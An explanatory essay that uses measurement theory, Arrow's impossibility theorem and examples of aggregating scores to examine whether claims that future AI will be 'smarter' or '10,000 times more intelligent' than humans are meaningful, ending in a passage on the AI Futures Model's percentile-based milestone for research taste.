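# Whether "smarter" and "more capable" still mean something for minds beyond human scale

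## What comparisons with human intelligence say, and the kinds of scale they assume

Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) often describe future systems as "smarter than humans", "far more capable" than any expert, or thousands of times more intelligent than anyone alive. These phrases are comparatives, which rank one thing in some respect against a reference point, such as a person, a group or a fixed standard. When a teacher calls one pupil smarter than another, both pupils are within the human range, the span of ability from the weakest to the best human on a given task. Forecasters use the same word for AI systems that would be outside that range, perhaps far outside it, and the word may not keep a definite meaning there.

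Much of the debate concerns superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains. Many forecasters expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI at about human level across most cognitive tasks, to come first. The comparison with human intelligence is older than either term. In 1951 Alan Turing warned that a thinking machine "might think more intelligently than we do". Wilks (2019) quotes this line at the start of a public lecture, *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* Later writers have often claimed much more than Turing, who said only that the machine might be more intelligent than us.

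### An order, a large distance and a ratio

*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) traces the idea of superintelligence to a 1965 paper by I. J. Good, who defines an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Such a machine has to beat the best human at each activity, including the strongest chess player at chess and the strongest algebraist at algebra. Although Good includes the word "far", his definition is mainly a ranking that places the machine above every human. Elon Musk made the same kind of comparison in April 2024, when he predicted AI "smarter than any one human", probably by the end of 2025 (Axios, *AI's flawed human yardstick*). He compared AI with individual people, which leaves out teams, firms and universities.

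Nick Bostrom's definition, from the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, requires more than a ranking. He defines a superintelligence as an intellect whose cognitive performance "greatly exceeds" that of humans in nearly every domain that matters. A system slightly better than the best human in every domain would rank above all humans but fail this definition, because the gap would be too small. The definition also doesn't specify which humans he means. Elsewhere in the book, in a passage that Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote, Bostrom describes a machine that first reaches a "human baseline", later matches the combined intellectual capability of all humanity, and finally becomes a "strong superintelligence" vastly above that total. A system could be far better than any single researcher in every field and still fall well short of what eight billion people can do together.

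The best-known numerical comparison comes from Masayoshi Son, chief executive of the Japanese investment group SoftBank, a major backer of OpenAI. Son said at a company conference in October 2023 that artificial superintelligence would arrive in 20 years and surpass human intelligence by a factor of 10,000, according to a Reuters report that CNN (2023) carried. This ratio is a stronger claim than saying that superintelligence would rank above human intelligence, or even far above it.

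It is also unclear what Son's figure of 10,000 compares superintelligence with. In the same speech he predicted that AGI would come within ten years and be ten times more intelligent than the sum total of all human intelligence. If the 10,000 figure refers to one person's intelligence, AGI would equal 80 billion people and the later superintelligence would be about eight million times less intelligent than that. Son presumably meant the sum in both places. But in June 2024 Son (2024), in *Realizing Artificial Super Intelligence (ASI) for the Evolution of Humanity*, told shareholders that AGI would be only as great as any human genius, while superintelligence would be "ten thousand times more intelligent than humans". He had lowered his description of AGI from ten times the species to one gifted person without changing the 10,000 figure for superintelligence. Fortune (2024) reported the figure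 that month with another reference point, the most intelligent person on the planet.

Son was already using the number in February 2017, when he spoke at a trade show of a computer brain with an IQ of 10,000, against 100 for people (Fortune, 2017). Dividing those scores gives a ratio of 100, but Pressman (2017), in *Computers Will Be Smarter Than People In 30 Years, SoftBank CEO Says*, reported the same speech as describing an IQ 1,000 times the average human's. In Seoul on 5 December 2025, according to RTHK's *Prodigal Son bowled over by advanced AI catch* (2025), Son said that the difference between a human brain and a goldfish's was 10,000 times and that people would be the fish. By June 2026 his annual message to shareholders, *Leading ASI's Four Key Areas to Become the No. 1 Platform Provider* (Son, 2026), no longer gave the figure and said only that superintelligence "will far surpass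 human intelligence", which is a distance claim like Bostrom's. When a podcast host asked about the 10,000 later that year, Son spoke instead of a thousand times smarter, "however you define it" (translated from the Chinese transcript in 华尔街见闻's *软银CEO孙正义最新访谈*).

### Which claims stay true when the numbers change

Measurement theory, the study of how numbers can represent properties, explains why it would be remarkable for a ratio to hold however one defines the quantity. This account follows van Rooij's *Measurement, and interadjective comparisons*, which applies the theory to comparative phrases in ordinary language. Measuring means assigning numbers to things so that relations among the numbers match relations among the things. Usually many assignments match equally well, and the choice between them is convention. Types of scale differ in how much they leave to convention.

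Race placings form an ordinal scale, which gives only order. We could give the first three runners 3, 2 and 1 points, or 500, 10 and 1. Both sets of numbers record only who beat whom. Changing from one assignment *f* to another, *g*, is permissible as long as *f*(x) > *f*(y) exactly when *g*(x) > *g*(y). "The winner beat the runner-up" stays true through all such changes, but "The winner beat the runner-up by more than the runner-up beat the third runner" is false for 3, 2, 1 and true for 500, 10, 1. Comparing those margins would require the runners' times, which placings don't record.

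Celsius temperature is an interval scale, which means that differences between temperatures can be compared but ratios of temperatures cannot. The scale can be changed by any rule of the form *g*(x) = α*f*(x) + β, with α greater than zero, where α changes the size of a degree and β moves the zero. Converting to Fahrenheit does both. A rise from 10 °C to 20 °C is twice a rise from 20 °C to 25 °C, and it is still twice as large in Fahrenheit, where the rises are 18 and 9 degrees. But the ratio of 20 °C to 10 °C changes, because the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50.

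Height has a true zero, so it is measured on a ratio scale. Only the unit is conventional, and the only permissible changes are of the form *g*(x) = α*f*(x). A man of 180 cm is twice as tall as a child of 90 cm, whatever the unit.

The test in all three cases is whether a claim stays true under every permitted rescaling. Only then is it meaningful on that scale, in the technical sense of the word. A claim that fails, like Son's, can still be roughly understood and need not be false. But its truth depends on which numbers someone chose, so two people could agree on every fact about the things compared and still disagree about the claim.

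Some claims that look safe fail the test. Nobody says that one person is three times as short as another, even though height permits ratios and "shorter than" is just the reverse of "taller than". Van Rooij explains why, drawing on work by the linguist Galit Sassoon. If shortness is some fixed number minus height, and nothing determines that number, then the zero point is arbitrary. Suppose two people score −6 and −2 for shortness, a ratio of three. Raising the fixed number by one changes their scores to −5 and −1, a ratio of five, though neither person's height has changed. A ratio stated with an adjective may therefore be meaningless even when a closely related quantity can be measured well.

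The test shows that bolder claims about intelligence need stronger scales. Good's core claim, that the machine ranks above every human, needs only an ordinal scale. Bostrom's "greatly" has no meaning on that scale, because one can shrink or stretch the gap between the machine and the best human without changing their order. "Greatly" needs at least an interval scale and another gap for comparison. "The machine is further above the best physicist than the best physicist is above a first-year student" would be a claim of the right form. Son's factor of 10,000 needs an interval scale that also has a true zero.

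### Why "twice as tall" is clear and "twice as smart" is not

Length gets its zero and its ratios from a physical procedure, laying objects end to end. The length of two sticks joined this way is the sum of their lengths. In symbols, *f*(x∘y) = *f*(x) + *f*(y), where *f* is length and ∘ stands for the joining. "Twice as tall as this box" therefore means as tall as two such boxes, one on top of the other.

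"Twice as smart" requires a way to combine minds so that their intelligence adds up. The obvious candidate is to put two people in a room, and this works for some tasks, since two clerks can check about twice as many invoices as one. But two people who cannot follow a proof do not add up to one who can. Son's phrase "the sum total of all human intelligence" assumes that minds can be added like lengths, and the reports of the speech give no rule for adding them. "Twice as smart" also requires a zero point, which is no easier to find. A stone could serve as the zero, but that would not by itself determine how far above it a goldfish or a person stands.

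A comparison can use something countable, such as cells. Fortune reported that Son predicted in the 2017 speech that the number of "brain cells" in chips would pass the number of neurons in a human brain in 2018. Counts have a true zero, so "ten thousand times as many cells" passes the rescaling test. But having more cells doesn't imply being smarter by the same factor, just as an orchestra with a hundred times as many players as a soloist isn't necessarily a hundred times as musical. The goldfish comparison seems to make this kind of inference, from a difference between brains to "10,000 times smarter than us".

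Intelligence may still turn out to have a ratio scale, as temperature did. At first, people could only rank things as warmer or colder. Thermometers then let them compare differences in temperature, and physicists eventually found an absolute zero, which made ratios meaningful. It is fair to hope for similar progress with intelligence. But the progress with temperature came from discoveries about heat, and the resulting ratios were very different from those the Celsius numbers had suggested. On the Kelvin scale, which starts at absolute zero, 20 °C is about 1.04 times 10 °C, not twice as much.

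### Why the yardstick works among people

People can often judge correctly who is smart without any of this apparatus, because the people they compare are so alike. Humans share a body plan and take tests that other humans wrote. Their upbringings are also broadly similar, with years of talk and care and usually some schooling. These similarities let people infer a lot from a little evidence. A pupil who does well on one set of puzzles will probably do well on another, and perhaps read a contract more carefully too.

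Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that this evidence comes from one species. Skill at the puzzles in an intelligence test may correlate with a wider set of capacities in humans, but a high score from a language model doesn't show that it has those capacities too. Tests for people also have little reason to cover what nearly everyone can do, such as picking out the shapes and positions of objects in a cluttered room or grasping with five fingers. Both take very complex processing, as engineers found when they tried to reproduce the first. A machine could therefore get the top score on a test and lack abilities that the examiners never thought to check. The computer scientist Zachary Lipton gave Axios a simpler example, the pocket calculator, which is far "smarter" than people at arithmetic and much less capable at higher mathematics. No human has that profile, so among humans skill at arithmetic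 can serve as a rough sign of mathematical ability.

Even what counts as a smart choice may depend on circumstances that humans share. Songyee Yoon, a games executive, observed in the same article that people explore and take risks when young and draw on what they have learned as they age, and that judging when to shift is part of being smart. An AI system has no comparable lifespan, so a schedule that is sensible for a person could be foolish for an AI. Human competence also depends on the setting. Chilson and Schwitzgebel note that almost all human plans would fail in the deep sea or interstellar space, and that people cannot sense electric fields in water.

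### Three questions in place of one

Asking whether a system is "smarter than humans" thus runs together matters that need separate answers.

In chess, where games have clear results, programs can be ranked beyond the best human. They beat the best players, and they can play each other to settle which program is stronger. Whether intelligence as a whole can be ranked this way is disputed. Kyunghyun Cho, a computer scientist at New York University, told Axios that it would be "a silly question" to ask whether AI is smarter or dumber than people, since intelligence has many dimensions. Good's wording avoids much of this objection, because a machine that surpasses everyone at every intellectual activity comes out ahead however one weighs the activities, but that condition is very demanding. In the same article, the neuroscientist Konrad Kording suggested a narrower condition, that an AI smarter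 than an individual human would have to be better at completely new problems, ones for which it had no data from people solving roughly the same thing.

Minds can be ranked by capability without any measure of the distance between them, as runners are ranked by their placings in a race. Within the human range, the gap between a novice and an expert gives a rough sense of what "much better" means. Beyond the best human, there are no people to serve as reference points, and the claim that a gap of a given size means the same there as it does within the human range needs an argument.

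A comparison can use a perfect scale and still not predict what a system will do. A spectator who knows only that a chess program outranks a grandmaster can predict the result with some confidence, but could not work out who will win a tennis match from the exact ratio of the players' heights. In his 2024 letter, Son infers an outcome directly from a ratio, writing that a superintelligence with ten thousand times human wisdom could cut traffic accidents "to a ten-thousandth of today's level". He gives no reason why the two numbers should match. How many accidents remain depends on brakes, ice, road layout and whether people let the system drive, and the figure of 10,000 contains no information about any of these.

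## Combining many abilities into one ranking

Calling an AI system smarter than a person requires aggregation, which means combining scores on several abilities into one overall ranking or number. Aggregation causes little trouble when comparing people with each other, because those who do well at one kind of task tend to do well at others. AI systems tend to have uneven profiles, far above humans at some tasks and below them at others. Some critics conclude that an overall comparison between AI systems and humans makes no sense.

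### No ladder and no neutral list

In his blog essay *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), the technology writer Kevin Kelly argues that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept because intelligence is not a single dimension. He asks readers to imagine ranking eight animals by intelligence, among them a parrot, an octopus, a squirrel and a gorilla. Nobody has evidence for any such ranking, since scientists have many measures for different types of thinking but no common one. A squirrel can remember for years where it left several thousand acorns, which is far beyond any human's ability, but it is dim in most other ways. Similarly, a calculator or a search engine far exceeds us in one respect. Kelly expects engineers to invent kinds of thinking that exist nowhere in biology, as they once built aircraft with propellers, and he would call the resulting minds different from ours rather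 than smarter.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel write that to get a single score, someone would have to list the types of cognitive task, weight each type, measure a system on all of them and combine the results, perhaps with a formula that sharply lowers the total for incompetence at an important task. The system might score an intelligence of 3.56 on "Model X", but there will always be a "Model Y", about equally plausible, that gives a very different number. Dropping humans as the standard doesn't help, because there are enormous numbers of possible goals and environments, and anyone who tries to draw up an unbiased list of them will find several lists that look equally fair and give different totals.

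Kelly's conclusion is stronger than this argument supports. If reasonable composites disagree about a comparison, it has no settled answer, but they may still agree about other comparisons. Chilson and Schwitzgebel themselves write that chess programs and self-driving cars are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness", and that judgement holds up even though narrowness is as hard to define as intelligence. How far Kelly is right therefore depends largely on how often reasonable composites disagree about comparisons between an AI system and a person, and small examples show how easily this can happen.

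### One system, one person and three tests

Suppose that examiners test a system and a person on mathematics, translation and planning a long project. The system scores 95, 90 and 20, and the person scores 60 on each. On the arithmetic mean the system is ahead:

(95 + 90 + 20) / 3 ≈ 68.3, against 60.

The geometric mean is the cube root of the three scores multiplied together, and on this measure the person is ahead:

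∛(95 × 90 × 20) ≈ 55.5, against 60.

Multiplying scores penalizes a low score more than adding them does. A firm has reason to multiply if it wants one agent to run a project from start to finish, where a failure at any stage ruins the rest. If it can give the translation to the system and the planning to somebody else, it has reason to add.

The ranking depends on the list of abilities as much as on the formula. Suppose the examiners split planning into two tests, one on drawing up a schedule and one on revising it when something goes wrong, and the system scores 20 on each while the person scores 60, as before. The system's arithmetic mean over the four tests is 56.25, which puts the person ahead on that measure too, although neither one's abilities have changed.

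The rankings from both means also depend on how each test is scaled. If the examiners double the marks on the planning test, the system has 95, 90 and 40 and the person has 60, 60 and 120. The arithmetic means become 75 and 80, which reverses their order. The geometric means keep their order, because doubling one test doubles both products. But their order can change if the zero point moves. If everybody gets 50 marks added to each original score, the system leads by 112.4 to 110 on the geometric mean, while the gap between the arithmetic means stays the same. Tests of mental ability rarely justify assuming that a mark is worth the same on every test, as adding scores requires, or that zero means none of the ability, as multiplying them requires.

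One could instead count abilities, without using marks, and call whoever is better at more of them smarter. The system then beats the person two to one. This majority rule is attractive because it needs only an ordinal scale for each ability, but it can fail when there are three or more minds to rank.

| | Mathematics | Translation | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 90 | 30 | 60 |
| System B | 60 | 90 | 30 |
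| Person | 30 | 60 | 90 |

System A is better than System B at mathematics and planning. System B is better than a person at mathematics and translation. The person is better than System A at translation and planning. If being smarter means being better at most of these three abilities, A is smarter than B, B is smarter than the person, and the person is smarter than A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) recounts how the Marquis de Condorcet found the same kind of cycle in elections in 1785, with voters in place of abilities.

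### Arrow's theorem and the word "smarter"

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the problem goes well beyond majority rule. His theorem concerned elections and other collective choices, but D'Ambrosio and Hedden, in *Multidimensional Adjectives*, apply it to words such as "healthy" and "athletic", which depend on several dimensions at once. For "smarter", the abilities take the place of the voters and the minds take the place of the candidates. We want a rule that takes in how the minds score on each ability and gives back an overall ranking. Six conditions seem reasonable:

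- The rule uses only the order of the minds on each ability. It takes no account of the size of a gap, and it never compares a gap in one ability with a gap in another.
- The result is a complete and consistent ranking, perhaps with ties. Any two minds have a place relative to each other, and there are no cycles.
- The rule gives an answer for every possible combination of scores (unrestricted domain).
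- A mind that is better at every ability ranks higher (weak Pareto).
- The order of two minds depends only on how those two score, and not on how some third mind scores (independence of irrelevant alternatives).
- There is no single ability such that whoever is better at it always ranks higher (non-dictatorship).

Arrow's result is that with three or more minds and a finite number of abilities, no rule meets all six.

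The case of two abilities shows why. Suppose a rule puts x above y when x is better at mathematics and y is better at planning. Now add a third mind, z, so that the order from best to worst is x, y, z on mathematics and y, z, x on planning. The rule still puts x above y, and it puts y above z because y is better at both. To be consistent, it must then put x above z, even though x is better only at mathematics. By independence, the ranking of x and z can't depend on y's scores, so the rule must put x above z whatever those scores are. Repeating the step with other minds extends the result to every pair, which makes mathematics the dictator.

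If all six conditions applied to "smarter", Kelly would be right, and we could say only that one mind is better than another in some respect. D'Ambrosio and Hedden find this implausible for most such adjectives, because people use them successfully all the time. So at least one condition must be dropped, though dropping any of them has drawbacks.

They regard weak Pareto as almost beyond dispute. Giving up non-dictatorship would mean that the slightest edge in one ability outweighs any deficit in all the others. Giving up independence allows a rule such as Borda counting, which awards points for each place in a ranking. If we rank only the system and the person from the first example, first place earns two points and second place one. The system comes first in mathematics and translation and second in planning, so it wins by five to four. Now suppose we add two models that are worse than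 the person at everything but better than the system at planning. First place is then worth four points and last place one, and the person wins by ten to nine. The person now counts as smarter than the system, although the abilities of both are unchanged.

D'Ambrosio and Hedden use "intelligent" as their example when discussing domain restriction. People rarely have both extremely high verbal intelligence and extremely poor spatial reasoning, so a rule that gives no answer for such a person might do little harm. But AI systems are just the kind of case that such a rule would leave out, so the restriction fails when the comparison includes machines. Many weaker domain conditions also still lead to impossibility results.

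Another option is to give up on a ranking that is both complete and consistent. If we accept cycles, we can use majority rule, though it also treats all abilities as equally important. That makes sense for voters, who have a claim to equal treatment, but not for abilities. If we accept gaps in the ranking instead, we can say that one mind is at least as smart as another only if it is at least as good at every ability. This rule never produces a cycle, but it can't rank two minds when each is better at something, and D'Ambrosio and Hedden doubt that overall comparisons are so often impossible.

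They think it more promising to use more information than the order of scores on each ability. If the gaps in different abilities are comparable, we can add up weighted scores. If each ability has a true zero and no negative values, we can multiply scores, with an exponent for each ability in place of a weight. Either method avoids the impossibility but leaves a choice among infinitely many sets of weights, so overall comparisons can be vague. On their account, a comparison is determinately true if it is true on every admissible way of combining the dimensions, determinately false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither. In the first example, if planning gets more than about 45 percent of the weight and mathematics and translation split the rest equally, the person is ahead. If nobody would sensibly give planning more than 40 percent, and a weighted sum is the right kind of formula,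 the system is determinately smarter. If sensible weights for planning fall on both sides of 45 percent, the claim is borderline, like calling a man of middling height tall.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a method that needs less information than a weighted sum. Examiners give grades, such as "excellent" or "poor", and each mind is ranked by its middle grade. The system's middle score is 90 and the person's is 60, so the system ranks higher. But "excellent" has to mean the same standard in planning as in translation. If standards can vary, an impossibility result closely related to Arrow's applies. The middle grade is also the same whether the system scores 20 at planning or zero.

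A proposal from the linguist Galit Sassoon, which D'Ambrosio and Hedden discuss, has a different problem. Sassoon suggests that someone is intelligent if they pass a threshold on enough dimensions, and tentatively adds that one person is at least as intelligent as another if the first passes at least as many thresholds as the second. Two minds can then tie even if one is better on every dimension. This may seldom matter among people, but it would be a serious defect for systems beyond the human range. Any two systems that passed every threshold chosen for humans would count as equally intelligent, however much their abilities differed.

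### Abilities on different kinds of scale

These methods assume that all the abilities have the same kind of scale, but they may not. The number of items a mind can hold in memory has a true zero, a score on a reasoning test might at best let us compare differences, and judges of essays may only be able to rank them. In *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, Hedden and Nebel (2024) ask how to combine such measures. We could reduce everything to rankings, which loses information, or turn the rankings into numbers, which requires an arbitrary choice.

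There is little mathematical work on the question, and it is discouraging. Anna Khmelnitskaya proved an impossibility theorem for abilities that fall into groups that can't be compared with each other. Her conditions resemble Arrow's, but they also require that very small changes in the scores not overturn a clear verdict. Any rule that satisfies them has to rely on a single group and ignore all the other abilities, even as tie-breakers. If this applied to intelligence, a ranking by reasoning scores could never take the essays into account.

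Hedden and Nebel consider several ways to avoid the theorem's conclusion. Dropping the requirement about small changes would allow rules under which a tiny loss in one ability outweighs any gain elsewhere. Allowing comparisons between groups seems to them close to nonsense, like comparing how courageous someone is with how honest they are. They think the mistake lies in how the theorem represents measurement. Suppose two observers record the length, width and height of the same objects, and one observer's numbers are double the other's. The observer with the larger numbers may think the objects are twice as long, wide and high, or may be measuring in half inches instead of inches. The numbers alone do not distinguish these cases, so the theorem requires the same ranking in both. Hedden and Nebel replace the numbers with the quantities themselves, such as a length of five inches. Changing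 the unit then leaves the quantities the same, and there is no longer a reason for a ranking to ignore real changes that have the same mathematical form.

The same idea removes one oddity in the three-test example. If a weight is an exchange rate, the number of mathematics marks that one planning mark is worth, then examiners who double the planning marks must halve the weight, and the system stays ahead. Somebody still has to choose the rate, and Hedden and Nebel do not propose one. They suspect that no single method suits every concept. Their argument allows for overall rankings of minds but does not identify a correct one.

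### Being better at everything

Some comparisons need no weights. Ed Felten, a computer scientist, answered Kelly in Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence* with an example from baseball. A center fielder has to run, throw, tell balls from strikes, and hit both accurately and with power. Every major league center fielder is far better than Felten at each of these skills, and so is better at playing center field. One player dominates another by doing at least as well on every task considered and better on at least one. Any formula that rewards improvement in each skill ranks the dominant player higher.

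Felten's example refutes the claim that a comparative with many dimensions is meaningless. Kelly himself uses such a comparative when he predicts that "no one entity will do all we do better", just as no single industrial machine can beat an average person at every physical task. His prediction can be true or false only if being better at everything we do means something. He argues that engineers cannot optimise every dimension at once, so a general-purpose mind will lose to specialised ones. But people are general-purpose too, so the trade-off gives us a reason to expect a general system to lose to a chess program at chess, not to expect it to lose to us.

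A reader of Felten's post asked whether we know the component skills of intelligence as well as we know those of a center fielder. We don't, and dominance holds only for the tasks someone has listed. Adding one task at which people are better would end a machine's dominance. A machine could also dominate every human while being only slightly better at each task, because dominance doesn't measure the size of the lead.

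Dominance over every human is still very demanding, since it means at least equalling the best human result on every task. A system can have a high average without coming near this. Suppose three specialists each score 100 on a different test and 40 on the other two, while a system scores 80 on all three. Ranked by average, the system is smarter than every specialist, 80 to 60, yet one of them beats it on each test. It therefore fails Good's definition, which requires a machine to surpass everyone at every intellectual activity.

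Many writers therefore settle for near-dominance, which allows a few exceptions. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue for it in *Doesn't intelligence consist of multiple skills?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They grant that it may be hard to say which of two siblings is smarter if one composes better music and the other writes better novels, but if one is better at a single thing and the other at two thousand, it starts to seem silly to call them equally smart. On another page of the supplement, *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, they agree that intelligence isn't a simple quantity but maintain that a qualitative gap can still open, as one did between chimpanzees and humans.

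Whether one weakness can outweigh many strengths depends on how the scores are combined. Suppose an AI leads a person by 10 points on each of two thousand skills and trails by 40 on one other. In a weighted average, the person is ahead only if that one skill has more than a fifth of the total weight, about 400 times an equal share. Few people would defend such a weighting. But if we multiply the scores instead, and the AI scores zero on that skill, its total is zero. That would be fair if everything else depended on the missing skill, as it might if the skill were noticing that a plan has failed.

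The number two thousand also depends on how we count. A system that translates between 45 languages has 1,980 translation skills, one for each direction between each pair, and a person who knows only English is worse than the system at all of them. Counted this way, an advantage of two thousand skills to one might only mean that the system is better at translation and the person is better at running a household. Yudkowsky and Soares avoid part of this problem because their argument doesn't depend on the count alone. They expect AI to surpass people at skills "of immense practical importance". That is a reasonable judgement about how much those skills should count, provided that somebody names them.

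The usual definitions of superintelligence and AGI refer to "virtually all" domains or "most" cognitive tasks, but they don't specify how to divide abilities into tasks, and the division can change the result. A system might beat people at 95 of 100 tasks. Dividing each of the other five into 20 narrower tasks, with people still ahead on all of them, would leave the system ahead on 95 of 195, just under half, even though its abilities hadn't changed. Bostrom's definition limits the domains to those "of interest", which depends on whose interests count. One mathematical proposal settles the weights by giving simpler environments more weight, which is also a choice.

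AGI Friday's *Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?* tries to avoid listing abilities by defining AGI as the point at which nobody can identify any way in which AI is less capable than humans. That makes the threshold depend on how hard people look. One reader doubted that this point would arrive, arguing that any system attempting something really big will run into things it is very bad at. The same reader noted that agents learn to work around their weaknesses, as people do when they turn on the light before entering a dark room. How much a missing skill matters may therefore depend on whether the task allows a workaround.

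### Larger than a person

*On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (2017) parodies this objection. It gives seven arguments that no machine could be larger than a human, modelled on well-known arguments against superhuman AI. One of them, which AGI Friday quotes, is that size might mean height, volume or weight, that humans vary on all three, and that there is "no single accepted measure of largeness". On this argument, any future machine will surely be larger than humans on some measures and smaller on others. Yet people can see that a truck is larger than a person without a theory of how to combine the measures.

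The joke works as a reply to Kelly because it has the same form as his argument and a false conclusion, but it cannot show that intelligence can be compared the way size can. Size has few dimensions, each with a true zero, and in solid objects they usually increase together. When they don't, "larger" becomes unclear too. A kilometre of fishing line is longer than any person but weighs less than an apple, and it would be odd to insist that it must be either larger or smaller than a person. Even where the order is clear, the ratio may not be. A statue with 10,000 times a person's volume and the same proportions is only about 21.5 times as tall, so "10,000 times larger" is ambiguous unless a dimension is specified. Son's factor of 10,000 would have this problem even if intelligence were as easy to measure as size.

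### How uneven AI systems have been

Whether an AI system is more like the truck or the fishing line is an empirical question, and the evidence goes out of date quickly. The online forum post *Let's stop making "Intelligence scale" graphs with humans and AI* reports that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 401 words when asked for exactly 269. The same model could program in Python and write in dozens of languages, a combination that the post describes as unimaginable in a human being. But OpenAI released o3 the day after the post appeared, and a reader who gave it the same task reported that it succeeded. A remark in the post about the game Pokémon also had to be corrected, because Gemini had in fact finished the game.

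Another reader defended the graphs, arguing that if AI goes from worse than humans at almost everything to better at almost everything in under five years, a single rising line is a fair picture of the change. The author thought one dimension described even that trend poorly. The line works at both ends, where either humans or AI are better at almost everything, but in between its height depends on the choices of whoever drew it.

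AGI Friday, written just after the release of xAI's Grok 4, rated the AI of the time far above people at chess and arithmetic and far below them at being a useful employee, even a remote one. But the best chess program is not the system anyone would try to hire. For this reason, a reader of the forum post objected to treating AI as one thing. One system translates English to German, and another beats the best players at Go. Tools also change what a system can do, since a chatbot that is poor at working out what a piece of code will do can find out if it is allowed to run the code. A profile of abilities therefore has to describe a particular system with particular tools.

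Even for a single system, an average hides uneven performance. Suppose that an AI agent completes 80 percent of the tasks of one kind and 25 percent of another. Changing the mix of tasks could produce any overall rate between 25 and 80 percent, so the average reveals little about how well the agent would do a particular job. The two rates alone would not show where the agent is better or worse than people, since people also fail at some tasks more than at others.

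Whether one AI system is more capable than another can likewise depend on which composite is used. A research group might score two systems on an index of public tests and find that they tie, then grade them by hand on tasks from its own work and find that one leads by 15 points. These two composites are like Chilson and Schwitzgebel's Model X and Model Y, and each is a sensible summary of the performance it measures.

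## Percentiles and standard deviations past the best human

Combining several tests into one score requires a common scale. Test publishers create one for people by converting each result to a rank, the share of a human population that did worse. Some definitions of superintelligence extend this method to AI, but rank stops being informative once an AI is better than everyone.

### How an IQ score is made

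Suppose a publisher gives a test of 60 questions to 2,000 people of the same age, a sample that resembles the whole population. Someone who answers 40 correctly does better than 84 percent of them. The publisher finds the point on a normal curve, the symmetrical bell shape, that has 84 percent of the area to its left. That point is one standard deviation, the usual unit of spread, above the middle. By convention the middle is 100 and each standard deviation is worth 15 points, so this person has an IQ of 115. In symbols,

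IQ = 100 + 15 × Φ⁻¹(*p*),

where *p* is the share of the population that did worse and Φ⁻¹, the inverse normal function, turns a share into a number of standard deviations.

A score of this kind is norm-referenced, meaning it depends on how other people did. If harder questions lowered everyone's count without changing the order, every IQ would stay the same. The best of the 2,000 is about 3.3 standard deviations above the middle, which gives an IQ of 149, and the publisher already has to extend the curve beyond the sample for higher scores. The highest scorer among the eight billion people alive would have an IQ of about 195. The highest among the roughly 100 billion people ever born would have about 201, so scores above that would not correspond to anyone who has ever lived.

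In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that if we somehow established that a future AI had an IQ of 6,455, we would have no idea what it could do. It might not even have the general intelligence of an ordinary adult, since test scores are a poorer guide to wider abilities in machines than in people. Conversely, Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that an AI's strange errors do not by themselves show that it lacks outstanding general intelligence.

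Bostrom's IQ of 6,455 also isn't based on any population. It is about 424 standard deviations above the mean, and on a normal curve the odds against a score that high are a number with about 39,000 digits. An AI that answers all 60 questions correctly has outscored everyone who missed at least one, but its result is no better evidence for an IQ of 6,455 than for one of 300.

Very large scores of this form can be meaningful when the quantity has its own unit. If men average 176 cm with a standard deviation of 7 cm, a five-metre giraffe is about 46 standard deviations above them and has a "height quotient" of 794. No man is nearly that tall, but the number is still informative because centimetres continue past the tallest man. Test questions provide no such unit. How much more ability fifty correct answers represent than forty depends on which questions the publisher wrote.

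### One level for everything above the best human

Google DeepMind's scheme, usually called "Levels of AGI", uses percentiles to define levels of AI performance (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2024, *Position*). A Level 1 system performs as well as an unskilled person or somewhat better. Level 2 starts at the 50th percentile of skilled adults, Level 3 at the 90th and Level 4 at the 99th. A Level 5, or "superhuman", system outperforms 100 percent of humans. A system can be rated on one narrow task or across a wide range of tasks, and a general system at Level 5 counts as artificial superintelligence.

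The comparison group is adults who have the relevant skill, so only literate, fluent adults count for English writing. This is sensible, but the width of a level then depends on how many people practise the skill. If a million people do, the top one percent is 10,000 people, whose abilities may differ greatly. If only 50 do, Level 4 almost disappears, because a system that beats 49 of them has beaten only 98 percent.

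Morris and colleagues put Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, at Level 4, and the later chess programs Stockfish and AlphaZero at Level 5. Level 5 is the top of the scale, so a program that beat Stockfish in every game would also be at Level 5. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than the world's top scientists, is at Level 5 too, but the scale doesn't show whether its lead over people is larger or smaller than Stockfish's.

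The scale is even less informative about skills that no human has. Morris and colleagues suggest that a superintelligence might communicate with animals or decode thoughts from brain signals. If every human fails completely at a task, an AI needs only slight success to outperform them all. A system that could recognise a single whale call and one that could converse with whales would both be superhuman. Morris and colleagues designed the levels to track progress towards AGI, for which distinctions above the best human matter less. But they also expect concerns about extreme risks to arise mostly at Level 4 and in superintelligence, and the scale cannot distinguish between superintelligences.

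Scores with a maximum have the same fault as percentiles. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) rates systems on ten axes, each from 0 to 1. It converts a raw result *r* to (*r* − *L*)/(*U* − *L*), where *L* is a strong baseline and *U* is a target such as the performance of a team of experts, and counts anything above 1 as 1. With a baseline of 20 and a target of 100, raw results of 100 and 1,000 both score 1. Raising the target only raises the raw result at which systems start to tie.

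### Adding imaginary people

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) measures skill beyond the best human by imagining a larger number of humans. The project is a forecasting group known for the scenario AI 2027, and its model estimates when AI will reach a series of milestones. One milestone is the superintelligent AI researcher, which is defined by its "research taste", or skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. To qualify, an AI's lead over the best human researcher at the company building it must be twice that researcher's lead over the company's median researcher.

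A footnote explains how to measure these leads:

1. Imagine unlimited draws from the process that produced the company's researchers, for example by sampling from parallel Earths.
2. Starting from the AI's level of capability, look up its percentile in this population.
3. Convert the percentile into standard deviations with the inverse normal function, as for an IQ score.

If *s* is the number of standard deviations above the median, the AI reaches the milestone when

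*s*(AI) − *s*(top) = 2 × [*s*(top) − *s*(median)].

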